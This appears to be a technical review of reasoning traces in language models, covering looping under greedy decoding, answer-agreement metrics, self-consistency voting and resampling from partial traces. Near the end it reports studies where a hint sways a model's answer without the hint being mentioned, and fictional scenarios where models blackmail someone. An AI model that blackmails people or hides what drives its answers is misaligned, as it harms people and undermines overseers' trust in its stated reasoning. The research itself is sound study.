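Looping became rarer as the temperature rose. Most models looped more often on hard problems. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of responses to the 20 easiest.

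The two OpenThinker3 models learned from traces written by QwQ-32B. If they had learned its behaviour perfectly, they would loop as rarely as it does. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute much of the looping to errors in learning, and describe two ways such errors can cause loops under greedy decoding.

One cause of repetition under greedy decoding is a step that is hard to learn. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the training traces take the correct next step 70% of the time and restate a known fact 30% of the time. If the model can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones, it splits the 70% evenly among all five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact still has a probability of 30%, so greedy decoding chooses it. The model is then in nearly the same position as before and restates the fact again. Sampling would try one of the other five steps 70% of the time.

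Pipis and colleagues tested this by training a small model to navigate a graph with five branches, using the same 70/30 split between moving forward and returning to the start. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, worse than the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. When the training walks also explored wrong branches, accuracy rose from near zero with greedy decoding to about 72% at temperature 1. Sampling got the model out of the loop, but it still couldn't reliably identify the correct branch, so its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

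Loops can also form when no step is hard. In a second version of the task, all five branches were equally good, so each should have had a probability of 0.2. The trained model's estimates were slightly but persistently off, and it ranked the same branch first on 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding kept returning to that branch and reached the goal 44% of the time, compared with about 99% under sampling. Here the sampled walks were as short as a perfect learner's, so temperature fixed the problem almost completely.

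Once a loop starts, each repetition tends to raise the probability the model assigns to the next one. Pipis and colleagues saw this in real traces and reproduced it in the graph task by making one in every 1,000 training examples a looping walk.

In one reasoning trace, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair up twelve letters and kept restating that each pair was in alphabetical order. QwQ-32B did not get stuck when it continued from the text just before the final loop. Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, and GPT-5 judged that 34 of QwQ-32B's continuations contained a key insight, compared with one of the smaller model's. The smaller model therefore needed more than randomness to make progress at that point.

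Some loops could be mistaken for early commitment to an answer. Unlike the other models, the Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. They often found the answer and then repeated indefinitely that they were about to present it.

### Loops at temperature 0.6

Sampling does not always prevent loops. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, show that top-p truncation can make one inescapable. When the next token of the loop has a probability at or above the top-p threshold, truncation removes every alternative. Applying the temperature before truncation makes this easier. If $q$ is the token's unscaled probability, $T$ is at most 1 and the threshold $p$ is above one half, the token is certain to be the only one left whenever

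$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} \ge T \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At the re-run's temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, a token is certain to be chosen if its probability before temperature scaling is at least about 0.854. Sampling can therefore get as stuck as greedy decoding.

Chen and Wang repeated short passages up to 200 times in a model's context and calculated whether the model could still escape the repetition. At a top-p of 0.9, Llama 3.1 8B stayed locked in virtually all passages over the last ten repetitions, and the 7B distilled R1 model stayed locked in 88%. Without truncation, neither model stayed locked in any passage. These tests begin inside a loop, so they don't measure how often a model enters one.

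In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B generated 360 structured outputs, such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. At temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, 54 looped until the limit. Without top-p truncation, 40 still did, because a loop can last that long even if each token has a small chance of ending it. If each token of the loop has a probability of 0.9999, the chance of repeating for 3,000 tokens is 74%. At temperature 1 without truncation, none looped until the limit. Structured output leads to more repetition than mathematics, so these rates don't apply to MATH-500, but they are a reason to check Llama's sampled traces for loops.

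### The length figures in the re-run

Li and colleagues give only one average length per condition, with no spread or unit. The two changes go in opposite directions, so the re-run does not show that sampling generally makes reasoning longer.

The 2.7% fall for the distilled model is probably noise. In Arthur's study, the lowest standard deviation of log length between runs of the same problem at recommended temperatures was 0.20. If the distilled model's standard deviation were that low, the 95% interval for the average change would be about ±6%, with one greedy trace and three samples for each of 60 problems. Llama's 19.7% rise may be real, since by the same reasoning it would be statistically significant if the standard deviation of the log ratios were below about 0.71. However, this calculation treats a ratio of means as if it were an average log ratio.

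A few looping traces could change either result. Llama's average rose from 2,043 to 2,445, a total of about 72,000 over the 180 sampled traces. If the unit is tokens and a looping trace ran to 16,000, five such traces would explain the whole rise. The distilled model got 95% of its greedy answers right, so at most three of its 60 greedy traces could have looped without reaching an answer. But three traces of 30,000 tokens would contribute 1,500 to its greedy average of 2,800, which could hide a large change in typical length.

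The fall in Llama's accuracy alone can't explain its longer traces. The average length of correct traces, incorrect traces, or both must also have changed. If both groups had kept their average lengths from greedy decoding, the 6.7-point fall could produce the full increase in length only if incorrect traces averaged about 6,060 and correct ones about 33.

Even a real rise in length would not show that the extra text contributed little, because changing the decoding method changes which words the model writes as well as how many. Suppose sampling introduces mistakes into 30% of the traces that would otherwise have been correct, and the model then writes extra text that repairs two thirds of them. The traces would be longer and less accurate than the greedy ones, but without the extra text, accuracy would have fallen three times as far. The same average length and accuracy could also occur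 if the extra text did nothing.

Cutting traces short is a more direct test, because it changes how much reasoning the model can use without changing the earlier text. Li and colleagues' greedy cutting experiment offers little support for their inference here. In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the size of both models in the re-run, accuracy was 0.8 points higher after cutting at a confabulated step than after a nearby cut, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The clear effect was a gain of 5.6 points in models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. For the re-run, they could have cut each sampled Llama trace at the length of the greedy trace for the same problem. If accuracy had stayed near 60%, the additional length would have been largely unnecessary.

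### Trace length and human response times

In Arthur's study of human and model effort, sampling strengthened a finding from greedy decoding about reasoning length. He had 120 people each solve 40 short puzzles from a set of 160. Each puzzle gives the beginning and end of a story, and the solver chooses which of two events better explains what happened in between. He compared the log of people's average response time on each puzzle with the log of the number of reasoning tokens a model used. Because longer puzzles take longer to read, he used partial correlations to remove the effect of puzzle length.

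With greedy decoding, all seven reasoning models used more tokens on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.55. Arthur repeated the test on three of the models at their recommended temperatures and at temperature 2, averaging 25 runs per puzzle for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B and 10 for R1.

| | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended temperature | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
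| Correlation, one greedy run | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Correlation, recommended temperature | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Correlation, temperature 2 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Runs to stabilise, recommended temperature | 19 | 18 | 8 |
| Runs to stabilise, temperature 2 | more than 25 | 24 | 6 |
| Standard deviation of tokens, greedy | 2,801 | 558 | 759 |
| Standard deviation of tokens, sampled | 224 | 342 | 613 |

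The increases at the recommended temperatures were statistically significant for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B but not for R1. The direction of the greedy finding held, and the three models kept the same order. The correlation between human and model errors changed less consistently, rising from 0.42 to 0.51 for gpt-oss-20b and from 0.60 to 0.63 for Qwen3-32B but falling from 0.53 to 0.51 for R1.

Arthur treated an estimate as stable once the correlations from random subsets of the runs had a 95% interval narrower than 0.03 and adding another run barely changed the average. Subsets of a fixed pool necessarily give more similar correlations as they approach the size of the pool, so he also calculated how many runs would make each puzzle's average length precise enough. The result was 18 runs for gpt-oss-20b, 9 for Qwen3-32B and 5 for R1. By both methods, the three samples per problem in the published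 re-run would be too few for this kind of correlation.

#### Temperature or averaging?

The main comparison is between one greedy run and the average of many sampled runs, so averaging may explain some of the gain. If a greedy run is as noisy as a sampled one, the reliability formula for repeated samples implies that averaging 25 runs would raise gpt-oss-20b's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55 when the variance between runs of the same puzzle is about 0.86 times the variance between puzzles. The typical standard deviation between runs was 0.42 on the log scale, so the standard deviation between puzzles would have to be about 0.45. Trace lengths would then typically differ between puzzles by a factor of about 1.6. That is plausible, so averaging alone could account for the whole increase.

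The paper does not report the average correlation from a single sampled run, which would show how much of the gain comes from averaging and how much from sampling. For gpt-oss-20b, the gain would come entirely from averaging if this correlation were 0.41, and almost entirely from sampling if it were close to 0.55. Arthur favours the explanation that a single greedy run gives a noisy estimate for each puzzle.

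Loops probably explain the extreme spread of gpt-oss-20b's greedy token counts, but not its weaker correlation. A single trace of about 35,000 tokens among 160 ordinary ones would produce a standard deviation of 2,801. Arthur found that some greedy runs got stuck in long loops, but removing the worst outliers barely changed the correlations because the log scale had reduced their influence.

The runs at temperature 2 show the effect of temperature more clearly, because the number of runs stayed the same. For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation between trace length and difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.22. Noisier lengths caused part of this drop, since the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.42 to 1.63. But with a standard deviation of 0.45 between puzzles, the added noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.45. The rest of the drop suggests that trace length was less closely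 related to difficulty at temperature 2. R1's correlation hardly changed between temperatures 0.6 and 2, so the effect of temperature depends on the model.

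## Answer consistency across complete samples

In the re-run at temperature 0.6, the unanimity rate was 75% for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500 and 93% for the distilled R1 model on ProsQA. Li and colleagues take the 93% as support for early commitment. But the distilled model's accuracy already implies nearly all of that agreement, and agreement between finished runs does not show when each run reached its answer.

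### Four measures of agreement

Suppose a model answers one problem $k$ times, and $n_a$ of the samples end in answer $a$. Four common measures of consistency are

$$\text{unanimity} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if some } n_a = k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{pairwise agreement} = \frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{k(k-1)}$$

$$\text{majority share} = \frac{\max_a n_a}{k} \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_a \frac{n_a}{k}\log_2\frac{n_a}{k}$$

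The unanimity rate is the fraction of problems on which all samples give the same answer. Pairwise agreement is the chance that two different samples, picked at random, have the same answer. Entropy is zero when all samples agree and rises as the answers spread out. The table shows the four measures for ten samples of a problem.

| How the ten answers split | Unanimity | Pairwise agreement | Majority share | Entropy (bits) |
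|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 7, 3 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.7 | 1.36 |

Unanimity scores a problem with one differing answer the same as a problem where every answer differs, and it gets harder to achieve as the number of samples $k$ grows. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, three samples are all correct 73% of the time ($0.9^3$) and ten samples only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). A study with ten samples per problem would report much lower consistency than one with three, even for the same model on the same problems.

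Majority share and entropy also depend on $k$. If two answers are equally likely, the true share of each is 50%, but the majority share in three samples averages 75%, because one answer always gets at least two of the three votes. The average entropy is 0.69 bits instead of 1. Pairwise agreement has the same expected value for any number of samples, which makes it the best choice for comparing studies. Researchers with ten samples can also calculate unanimity over every set of three. For the 9–1 split, 84 of the 120 sets (70%) are unanimous.

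All four measures need a rule for when two answers are the same. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out that this is trivial on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is one letter. On MATH-500, a program has to treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. It also needs a rule for traces with no readable answer, because otherwise three such traces could count as agreement.

### Why greedy decoding provides no baseline

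Three greedy runs of the same problem should produce identical text, so their unanimity rate should be 100% for any model. The re-run therefore has no greedy figure to compare with the 75% and 93%, and we can't tell whether consistency held up under sampling.

In practice, repeated greedy runs sometimes give different answers. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Their "total agreement rate" for answers is the unanimity rate with $k = 10$. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's rate was 99.6% on a navigation task but 50.0% on college mathematics, and Mixtral 8x7B's rate on college mathematics was 7.0%. Agreement tended to be lower when outputs were longer, so reasoning models, which write long outputs, may agree less often.

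Atil and colleagues used hosted versions of these models and could only speculate about why the outputs varied. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without speed optimizations, the output was the same every time. A unanimity rate below 100% under greedy decoding therefore mostly reflects the hardware and software serving the model, so it isn't a useful baseline for sampling.

A better comparison is how often sampled answers match the greedy answer to the same problem. If the greedy trace were a typical draw, sampled answers would match its answer as often as they match each other. A lower match rate would mean that greedy decoding often ends in an unusual answer. Li and colleagues had the answers needed for this calculation but did not report it.

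### How much agreement to expect from accuracy

Samples that are all correct necessarily agree, so an accurate model will be consistent however it reasons. Suppose a problem has $m$ possible answers, the model is right with probability $p$, and the wrong answers are equally likely. The chance that $k$ independent samples all agree is

$$p^k + (m-1)\left(\frac{1-p}{m-1}\right)^k$$

With three samples, this gives the following.

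| Chance of a correct answer | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 28.0% | 22.3% | 21.7% |
| 90% | 73.0% | 72.9% | 72.9% |

The number of answer options strongly affects agreement between samples when the model is guessing, but hardly affects it when the model is usually right. On open-ended mathematics, wrong answers are not equally likely, because many samples may make the same mistake. Samples can then agree on wrong answers much more often than the formula predicts.

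Benchmarks also mix easy and hard problems, which raises agreement further. A model that always solves the same 60% of problems and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others has 60% accuracy and a 100% unanimity rate. If it instead had a 60% chance of solving each problem, its unanimity rate in the table would be at most 28%. For an average accuracy of $A$, the expected share of problems on which all $k$ samples are correct lies between $A^k$ and $A$. Problems on which all samples give the same wrong answer add to the unanimity rate.

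### The distilled R1 model on ProsQA

Each ProsQA question has two options. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), which describes how the dataset was built, gives the example "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" The model is given a list of statements about made-up categories and has to find a chain of them linking Tom to one of the two. The options appear in random order, so a model that guessed would be right half the time, and three guesses would all agree 25% of the time.

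The rounded figures from the re-run imply that whenever all three samples for a problem agreed, they were correct. An accuracy of 0.972 means that 175 of the 180 samples were correct, and a unanimity rate of 0.93 means that the samples agreed on 56 of the 60 problems. Each of the other four problems had at least one wrong sample, so at most one of the five wrong samples could belong to a unanimous problem, and a unanimous wrong answer would require three.

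The 93% unanimity rate therefore adds almost no information beyond the accuracy. With five wrong samples and two possible answers, the rate had to be between 92% (five problems with one error each) and 98% (one problem with three errors and another with two). The observed 93% is near the bottom of this range. If every problem had the same 97.2% chance of a correct answer, the formula would also give about 92%.

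The near-zero scores that Li and colleagues report for ProsQA without reasoning are also questionable, because each question has only two options and guessing should score about 50%. The models may have answered in the wrong format, or the scoring program may have missed their answers. The scores are therefore weaker evidence against early commitment than they first seem.

### Llama on MATH-500

Llama's unanimity rate is more informative, because its accuracy left much more room for variation. Again working from rounded figures, 108 of its 180 samples were correct, and its samples agreed on 45 of the 60 problems. Let $u$ be the number of unanimously correct problems and $c$ the number of correct samples on the 15 problems with mixed answers. Then

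$$3u + c = 108$$

A problem with mixed answers can have at most two correct samples, so $c$ is between 0 and 30, and $u$ is between 26 and 36. On the other 9 to 19 unanimous problems, all three samples must have agreed on a wrong answer. If the mixed problems averaged one correct sample each, there would be 14 unanimous wrong answers.

So between 20% and 42% of Llama's unanimous problems were unanimously wrong. Llama's accuracy does not determine its unanimity rate, since 108 correct samples are compatible with any rate from 0% to 100%. The 75% unanimity rate shows that Llama usually gives the same final answer when it repeats a problem, including on many problems it gets wrong. It could reach a unanimous wrong answer by misreading the question in the first line of every trace or by making the same arithmetic mistake in the last line.

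### A stable answer can still come late

Suppose a model must compute 17 × 24 and cannot do so without writing out the steps. In one run it adds 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. In another it adds 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168. In a third it computes 17 × 25 = 425 and subtracts 17. Every run ends in 408, so the unanimity rate is 100%, but the model did not have the answer in any run until the final addition or subtraction.

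Suppose another model picks one of two options at random in its first sentence and spends the rest of the trace justifying it. It chooses early in every run, but three samples all give the same answer only 25% of the time. Agreement between finished runs therefore measures how stable the final answer is across samples, not when the model reached it.

The same applies to the 93% on ProsQA. If their few errors were distributed across problems in the same way, a model that had the answer after its first sentence would have the same unanimity rate as one that found it at the last link of the chain.

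If every run ends in 408, the answer is fixed from the start in the sense that anyone who had seen earlier runs could predict it. This does not mean that the model has already computed it. Pressing the keys on a pocket calculator determines the result of a long division, but the calculator still has to compute it. Claims of early commitment concern what the model has already computed. They imply that the model does not need the remaining text to reach the answer, whereas the model in the 17 × 24 example would fail without it.

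Disagreement between samples is more informative than agreement. All samples of a problem start from the same hidden states, so if their final answers differ, the answer was not fixed before the first sampled token. This rules out the most extreme form of early commitment on Llama's 15 mixed problems and the distilled model's four, but the answer could still have been fixed a sentence or two later, once the samples had begun to differ.

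### Self-consistency voting

Researchers first made wide use of agreement between samples as a way to improve accuracy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many chains of thought for a question and taking the most common final answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Wang et al. (2022) expected correct reasoning to reach the same answer by different routes, and mistakes to lead to different answers. Choosing the most common answer among 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Accuracy was also higher on questions where more samples agreed with the most common answer, and they suggested using the share of samples that agreed to estimate the model's uncertainty.

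That comparison changes both the decoding method and the number of answers, so the gain does not mean that a typical sample beats greedy decoding. For UL2-20B, a smaller model, accuracy on the AQuA algebra questions was 23.6% with greedy decoding and 19.7% with one sample, though the difference could be due to chance. Voting over more samples raised accuracy to 25.3%. Voted accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for the average accuracy of sampled runs.

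Voting helps only if the answers come from separate attempts. On a question with two options, a model that is right 60% of the time gets a correct majority in 65% of cases with three independent samples and in about 90% with 41. Forty-one greedy runs would all give the same answer, so voting would not change accuracy. Beam search falls between greedy decoding and sampling because it tends to produce similar texts. Wang and colleagues found that, with the same number of paths, UL2-20B scored 21.2% on AQuA when voting over beam-search outputs and 25.3% when voting over samples. Continuations of one partial trace are also less independent than complete samples because they share all the text before the cut.

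Even complete samples are independent only in their random token draws. They all come from the same model, so they are subject to the same systematic errors. If the model is right only 40% of the time on a two-option question, a majority vote among 41 samples is right about 10% of the time. In that case, agreement among the samples is strong evidence of what the model tends to answer, but poor evidence that the answer is correct.

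For example, voting among Llama's three samples could not have fixed the 9 to 19 problems that all three got wrong. On the mixed problems, the outcome depends on whether most of the samples were correct. By the same arithmetic as before, a majority vote would have solved between 31 and 41 of the 60 problems, compared with an average of 36 for a single run. In Li and colleagues' own voting experiment, the average effect was close to zero or negative for the models they tested.

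### Voting and early answers in one study

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested both majority voting and early answering. He gave 100 GSM8K problems to four models, sampled 1, 5 and 20 chains of thought per problem at temperature 0.7, and took the majority answer. He also asked each model for the final answer alone at temperature 0. If this direct answer differed from the answer at the end of a chain, he counted the chain as faithful because he took the difference to mean that the reasoning had changed the answer.

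| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Share of chains that changed the answer, with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0%, 90.0%, 86.0% | 54.0%, 51.0%, 49.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 27.0%, 89.1%, 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0%, 99.0%, 98.0% | 44.0%, 47.6%, 54.1% |
| Gemini-3-flash-preview | 81.0%, 86.0%, 83.0% | 26.0%, 21.2%, 21.7% |

Mehta concludes that the effect of voting on faithfulness depends on the model. He suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 "overthinks" when it has to produce several chains and so abandons correct first impressions.

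The number of samples cannot explain why Claude's score rose from 27.0% to 89.1% and then fell to 66.1%. The model generates each chain independently, and the score is an average over individual chains, so taking more samples should make the average more precise without changing its expected value. Voting happens only after the chains are finished, so it cannot affect them. The cause could be a change in how the service ran the model or how the program extracted its answers.

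There are also reasons to be cautious about other figures. For a single sample, the paper gives a 95% interval of 50% to 58% around GPT-5.2's 54.0%, but 100 yes-or-no results should give an interval of about 44% to 64%. Claude's reported accuracy of 74.3% is impossible on 100 problems, and the paper's count of problems gained and lost implies 74. The only statistically significant change in accuracy was GPT-5.2's rise to 90.0% with five samples (p = 0.031), which would not be significant after correcting for the eight comparisons Mehta made.

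The early-answer test also shows only whether the model can reach the same answer without reasoning. A match does not prove that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer when the model did reason. Mehta acknowledges that asking for a bare answer may change how the model processes the question. The test is also applied only before any reasoning, so it cannot distinguish a model that settles on its answer in the second sentence from one that does so in the last.

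The DeepSeek-v3.2 result is still a useful real example to set beside 17 × 24. With one chain per problem, the model got 98 of 100 problems right. At that accuracy, three samples should all agree on at least about 94% of problems, slightly above the distilled R1 model's rate on ProsQA. But the direct answer differed from the chain's answer on 44 problems, and the chain was right on at least 42 of those. Some of these differences may come from the 50-token limit on direct answers, which could have cut the model off if it began to explain itself. If most of the differences are real, then on many problems DeepSeek-v3.2 reached a highly stable answer that it did not have before it started reasoning.

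## Resampling from a partial trace

Resampling from a partial trace shows when a run reached its answer, while complete samples show only how often the model ends in the same answer. A researcher cuts a trace after some step, lets the model continue from there many times, and counts the final answers. Repeating this at later cuts shows how the odds of each answer change as the trace grows.

### The answer distribution after each step

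Let $y_{\le t}$ be the first $t$ steps of a trace on problem $x$. The answer distribution given that prefix is

$$q_t(a) = P_{T,p}(\text{final answer} = a \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

The researcher estimates it by drawing $m$ continuations at a stated temperature and top-p and taking the share that end in $a$. At $t = 0$ there is no prefix, so the continuations are ordinary complete samples.

If the trace was itself sampled at the same settings, its original ending is one more draw from $q_t$. Averaged over many sampled traces, the distribution therefore cannot drift:

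$$\mathbb{E}\,[q_t(a)] = q_0(a)$$

If one sampled trace raises an answer's share from 40% to 100%, others must lower it. This constraint does not apply to greedy traces, so their prefixes can favour an answer that sampled runs rarely give.

### Defining a settling point

The settling point is the first step from which one answer keeps at least a chosen share $\theta$ of the continuations:

$$s_\theta = \min\{\,t : \text{for some } a,\ q_u(a) \ge \theta \text{ for all } u \ge t\,\}$$

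The condition covers all later steps because a model can favour an answer for a while and then drop it. Every trace that ends in an answer has a settling point, since the share reaches 100% once the answer is final, so the useful information is how early that point comes. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used a strict version, counting a model as converged once more than 98% of 100 continuations gave the same answer.

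A finite number of continuations leaves some uncertainty. If all $m$ agree, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true share is $0.05^{1/m}$.

| Agreeing continuations | 95% lower bound on the true share |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |
| 149 of 149 | 0.98 |

Even if all twenty continuations agree, the model could still give a different answer one time in seven. With 100 continuations, at least 99 must agree to pass the 98% rule, and 99 agreeing gives a lower bound of about 0.95 on the agreement rate.

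Requiring perfect agreement causes the opposite problem. Suppose the true share is 99% at each of the last 50 steps, with 20 continuations per step. The chance that all 1,000 continuations agree is about 4 in 100,000, so the measured settling point would almost always come too late. If the threshold is 18 out of 20, the chance that at least one of those steps falls below it is about 5%.

### A settling point belongs to a decoding setting

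Temperature and top-p affect a settling point by changing which prefixes the model reaches and how widely the continuations from each prefix vary.

Suppose one token decides between two answers, and the model gives the likelier token a probability of 0.86 at temperature 1. Without truncation, 86% of the continuations sampled from just before that token end in the same answer. At temperature 0.6, the token's probability rises to 0.954, so top-p sampling at 0.95 removes the alternative and all the continuations agree. If an answer counts as settled when at least 90% of continuations agree, it is settled before the token at temperature 0.6 but only after it at temperature 1, although the text and hidden states are identical.

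A study of greedy and sampled traces should therefore separate these effects. It can test whether greedy prefixes settle earlier by continuing both kinds of trace at the same sampling settings, and measure how much the spread matters by continuing the same prefix at several settings.

A single greedy continuation doesn't measure the spread of answers, because it gives one answer whether the split is 55 to 45 or 100 to 0.

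Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, cut greedy traces from seven models on AIME 2024 and 2025 at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They drew one continuation from each cut, either greedily or at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95. In their greedy examples, the answers often converged quickly on problems the model solved and fluctuated on problems it failed.

A greedy continuation of a greedy trace should reproduce the rest of the trace wherever the cut falls, so something else must have caused that fluctuation in the answers. It could be rounding, the way the partial trace was put back into the prompt, or the limit of 8,192 new tokens per continuation, which allows a longer total trace when the cut comes later. The fluctuation may still be a sign of fragile reasoning, but it does not estimate $q_t$.

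### Forking paths

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used resampling to test whether a single token can change the outcome of a text. They studied GPT-3.5, which is not a reasoning model, on seven tasks with about 30 questions each. At every token of a base text, they took up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They also drew 300 complete samples per question.

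To see what the text itself had changed, they measured how far the answer distribution had moved from its starting point:

$$d_t = \sqrt{\sum_a \big(q_t(a) - q_0(a)\big)^2}$$

A statistical model then detected at least one abrupt change in $d_t$ in 27% of grade-school maths problems, 43% of MMLU general knowledge questions and 63% of puzzles about joining the last letters of names, but in none of the coin-flip puzzles. Where it detected none, the language model had usually favoured one answer throughout.

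In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress. Continuations sampled from points before the 34th token of the greedy text most often gave the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At that token the greedy text named Mia Sara, and nearly all continuations sampled from then on gave that wrong answer. The greedy run therefore settled early, but on an answer that was not the most common among sampled runs. In a physics question, the final answer stayed uncertain until the model wrote the digit that determined it. That digit had a probability of 54%, and the main alternative had 29%.

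These results show that greedy text can hide forks, but they are weaker evidence about how abrupt the changes are. The paper's definition of the distribution weights each sampled continuation by its probability. Sampling already favours probable continuations, so this weighting counts probability twice and can let a few continuations dominate the estimate. Giving every sampled answer equal weight avoids the problem.

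### Predictable answers and available answers

If all continuations from a prefix reach the same answer, an observer can predict that answer from the prefix, but the model may still need the rest of the trace to compute it. For example, a model that always computes 17 × 24 correctly has a settling point at step 0, before it has multiplied anything.

The published re-run has the same problem. The distilled R1 model was so accurate on ProsQA that on most problems its answer would count as settled before the first token. A settling point at step 0 does not show what the trace contributed, so the comparison with $q_0$ is needed.

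Forcing an answer adds the missing information by testing whether the model can already answer. In the table below, a forced answer matches if it is the same as the most common answer among the continuations.

| Continuations | Forced answer | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly agree | Matches | The model can already give the answer it will almost certainly reach, so it probably does not need the remaining text to find it. |
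| Mostly agree | Does not match | The outcome is predictable, but the model probably still has to work it out in the remaining text. |
| Often disagree | Matches | The model has a leading guess that later reasoning often overturns. |
| Often disagree | Does not match | The answer is still open, and a forced answer is a poor guide to where the trace will end. |

Only the first combination is good evidence of early commitment, with some exceptions. On a question with two options, a guess matches half the time. The forced answer may also have matched before any reasoning, in which case the model could have had the answer from the start. In the second combination, the model may have the answer but fail to give it in the required format.

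### A plan can fix the outcome before the calculation

Bogdan and colleagues found a case where a trace's likely outcome changed well before the model had calculated the answer. They sampled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 on ten competition problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace and drew 100 continuations at each sentence.

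One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits, at four binary digits each, make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading zero doesn't count. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, the share of continuations that reached the correct answer steadily fell. At sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. The model reached 19 only in sentences 34 to 41, after doing the conversion.

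Bogdan and colleagues note that forcing the model to answer immediately misses the importance of sentence 13. The plan in that sentence made the correct answer much more likely, but the model still had to carry it out. A researcher who looked only at the continuations could wrongly conclude that the model had already computed the answer at sentence 13.

The same distinction appears across their 20 traces. To measure a sentence's importance, they compared the continuations that follow it with those in which the model wrote something different in its place:

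$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer with sentence $S_i$ kept, and $A'$ is the final answer when the model writes a replacement $T_i$ with a different meaning. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two answer distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. By this measure, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had larger effects than calculations. When Bogdan and colleagues compared forced answers before and after each sentence, calculations had the largest effects. One would expect both results if plans often determine which answer a trace will reach and calculations give the model that answer.

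The problems were selected because the model's answers to them varied, so the results do not show how early the model settles on an answer to an easy problem. Ten problems are also too few to estimate when it typically settles.

### Does a hint settle the answer at once?

*Thought Branches* (Macar et al., ICLR 2026), a follow-up study, applied resampling to a suspected case of early commitment. If a prompt says that a professor favours option B, a model often moves towards B without mentioning the hint. One explanation is that it decides on B immediately, then writes the reasoning to justify it.

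Macar and colleagues tested this with the same 14B distilled model at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. They found 40 MMLU problems where a hint towards a wrong answer raised that answer's share by at least 10 percentage points over 100 samples. For each problem, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then cut the trace after every sentence, attached each partial trace to the question without the hint, and drew 100 continuations.

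The share of continuations ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without any single sentence causing the increase. Across all the traces, the word "Wait" was 30% less common when the prompt contained a hint, so the hint also made the model less likely to reconsider. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint biases many small decisions in a largely genuine reasoning process.

The experiment measures how strongly the written text favours the hinted answer when the hint is removed from the prompt. It doesn't show when the original model's answer became fixed, because that model still had the hint in its prompt. Its answer might have been fixed as B from the first sentence, even if a model without the hint needed a whole page of the text before it answered B. Continuing the same prefixes with the hint still in the prompt would test this. If nearly all of those continuations ended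 in B from the first sentence onward, the answer was fixed long before the text alone was enough to produce it.

### What edited traces can miss

Macar and colleagues also found that the effect of inserting a sentence into a trace depends on where the sentence comes from. They used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing, and inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had little effect on the final decision. The researchers also resampled from the insertion point until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

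In the blackmail scenario, the text after an inserted sentence was unchanged in 25% to 28% of cases when the sentence came from elsewhere, and in 11% when the model had produced it. Models therefore seem more likely to ignore text that does not fit.

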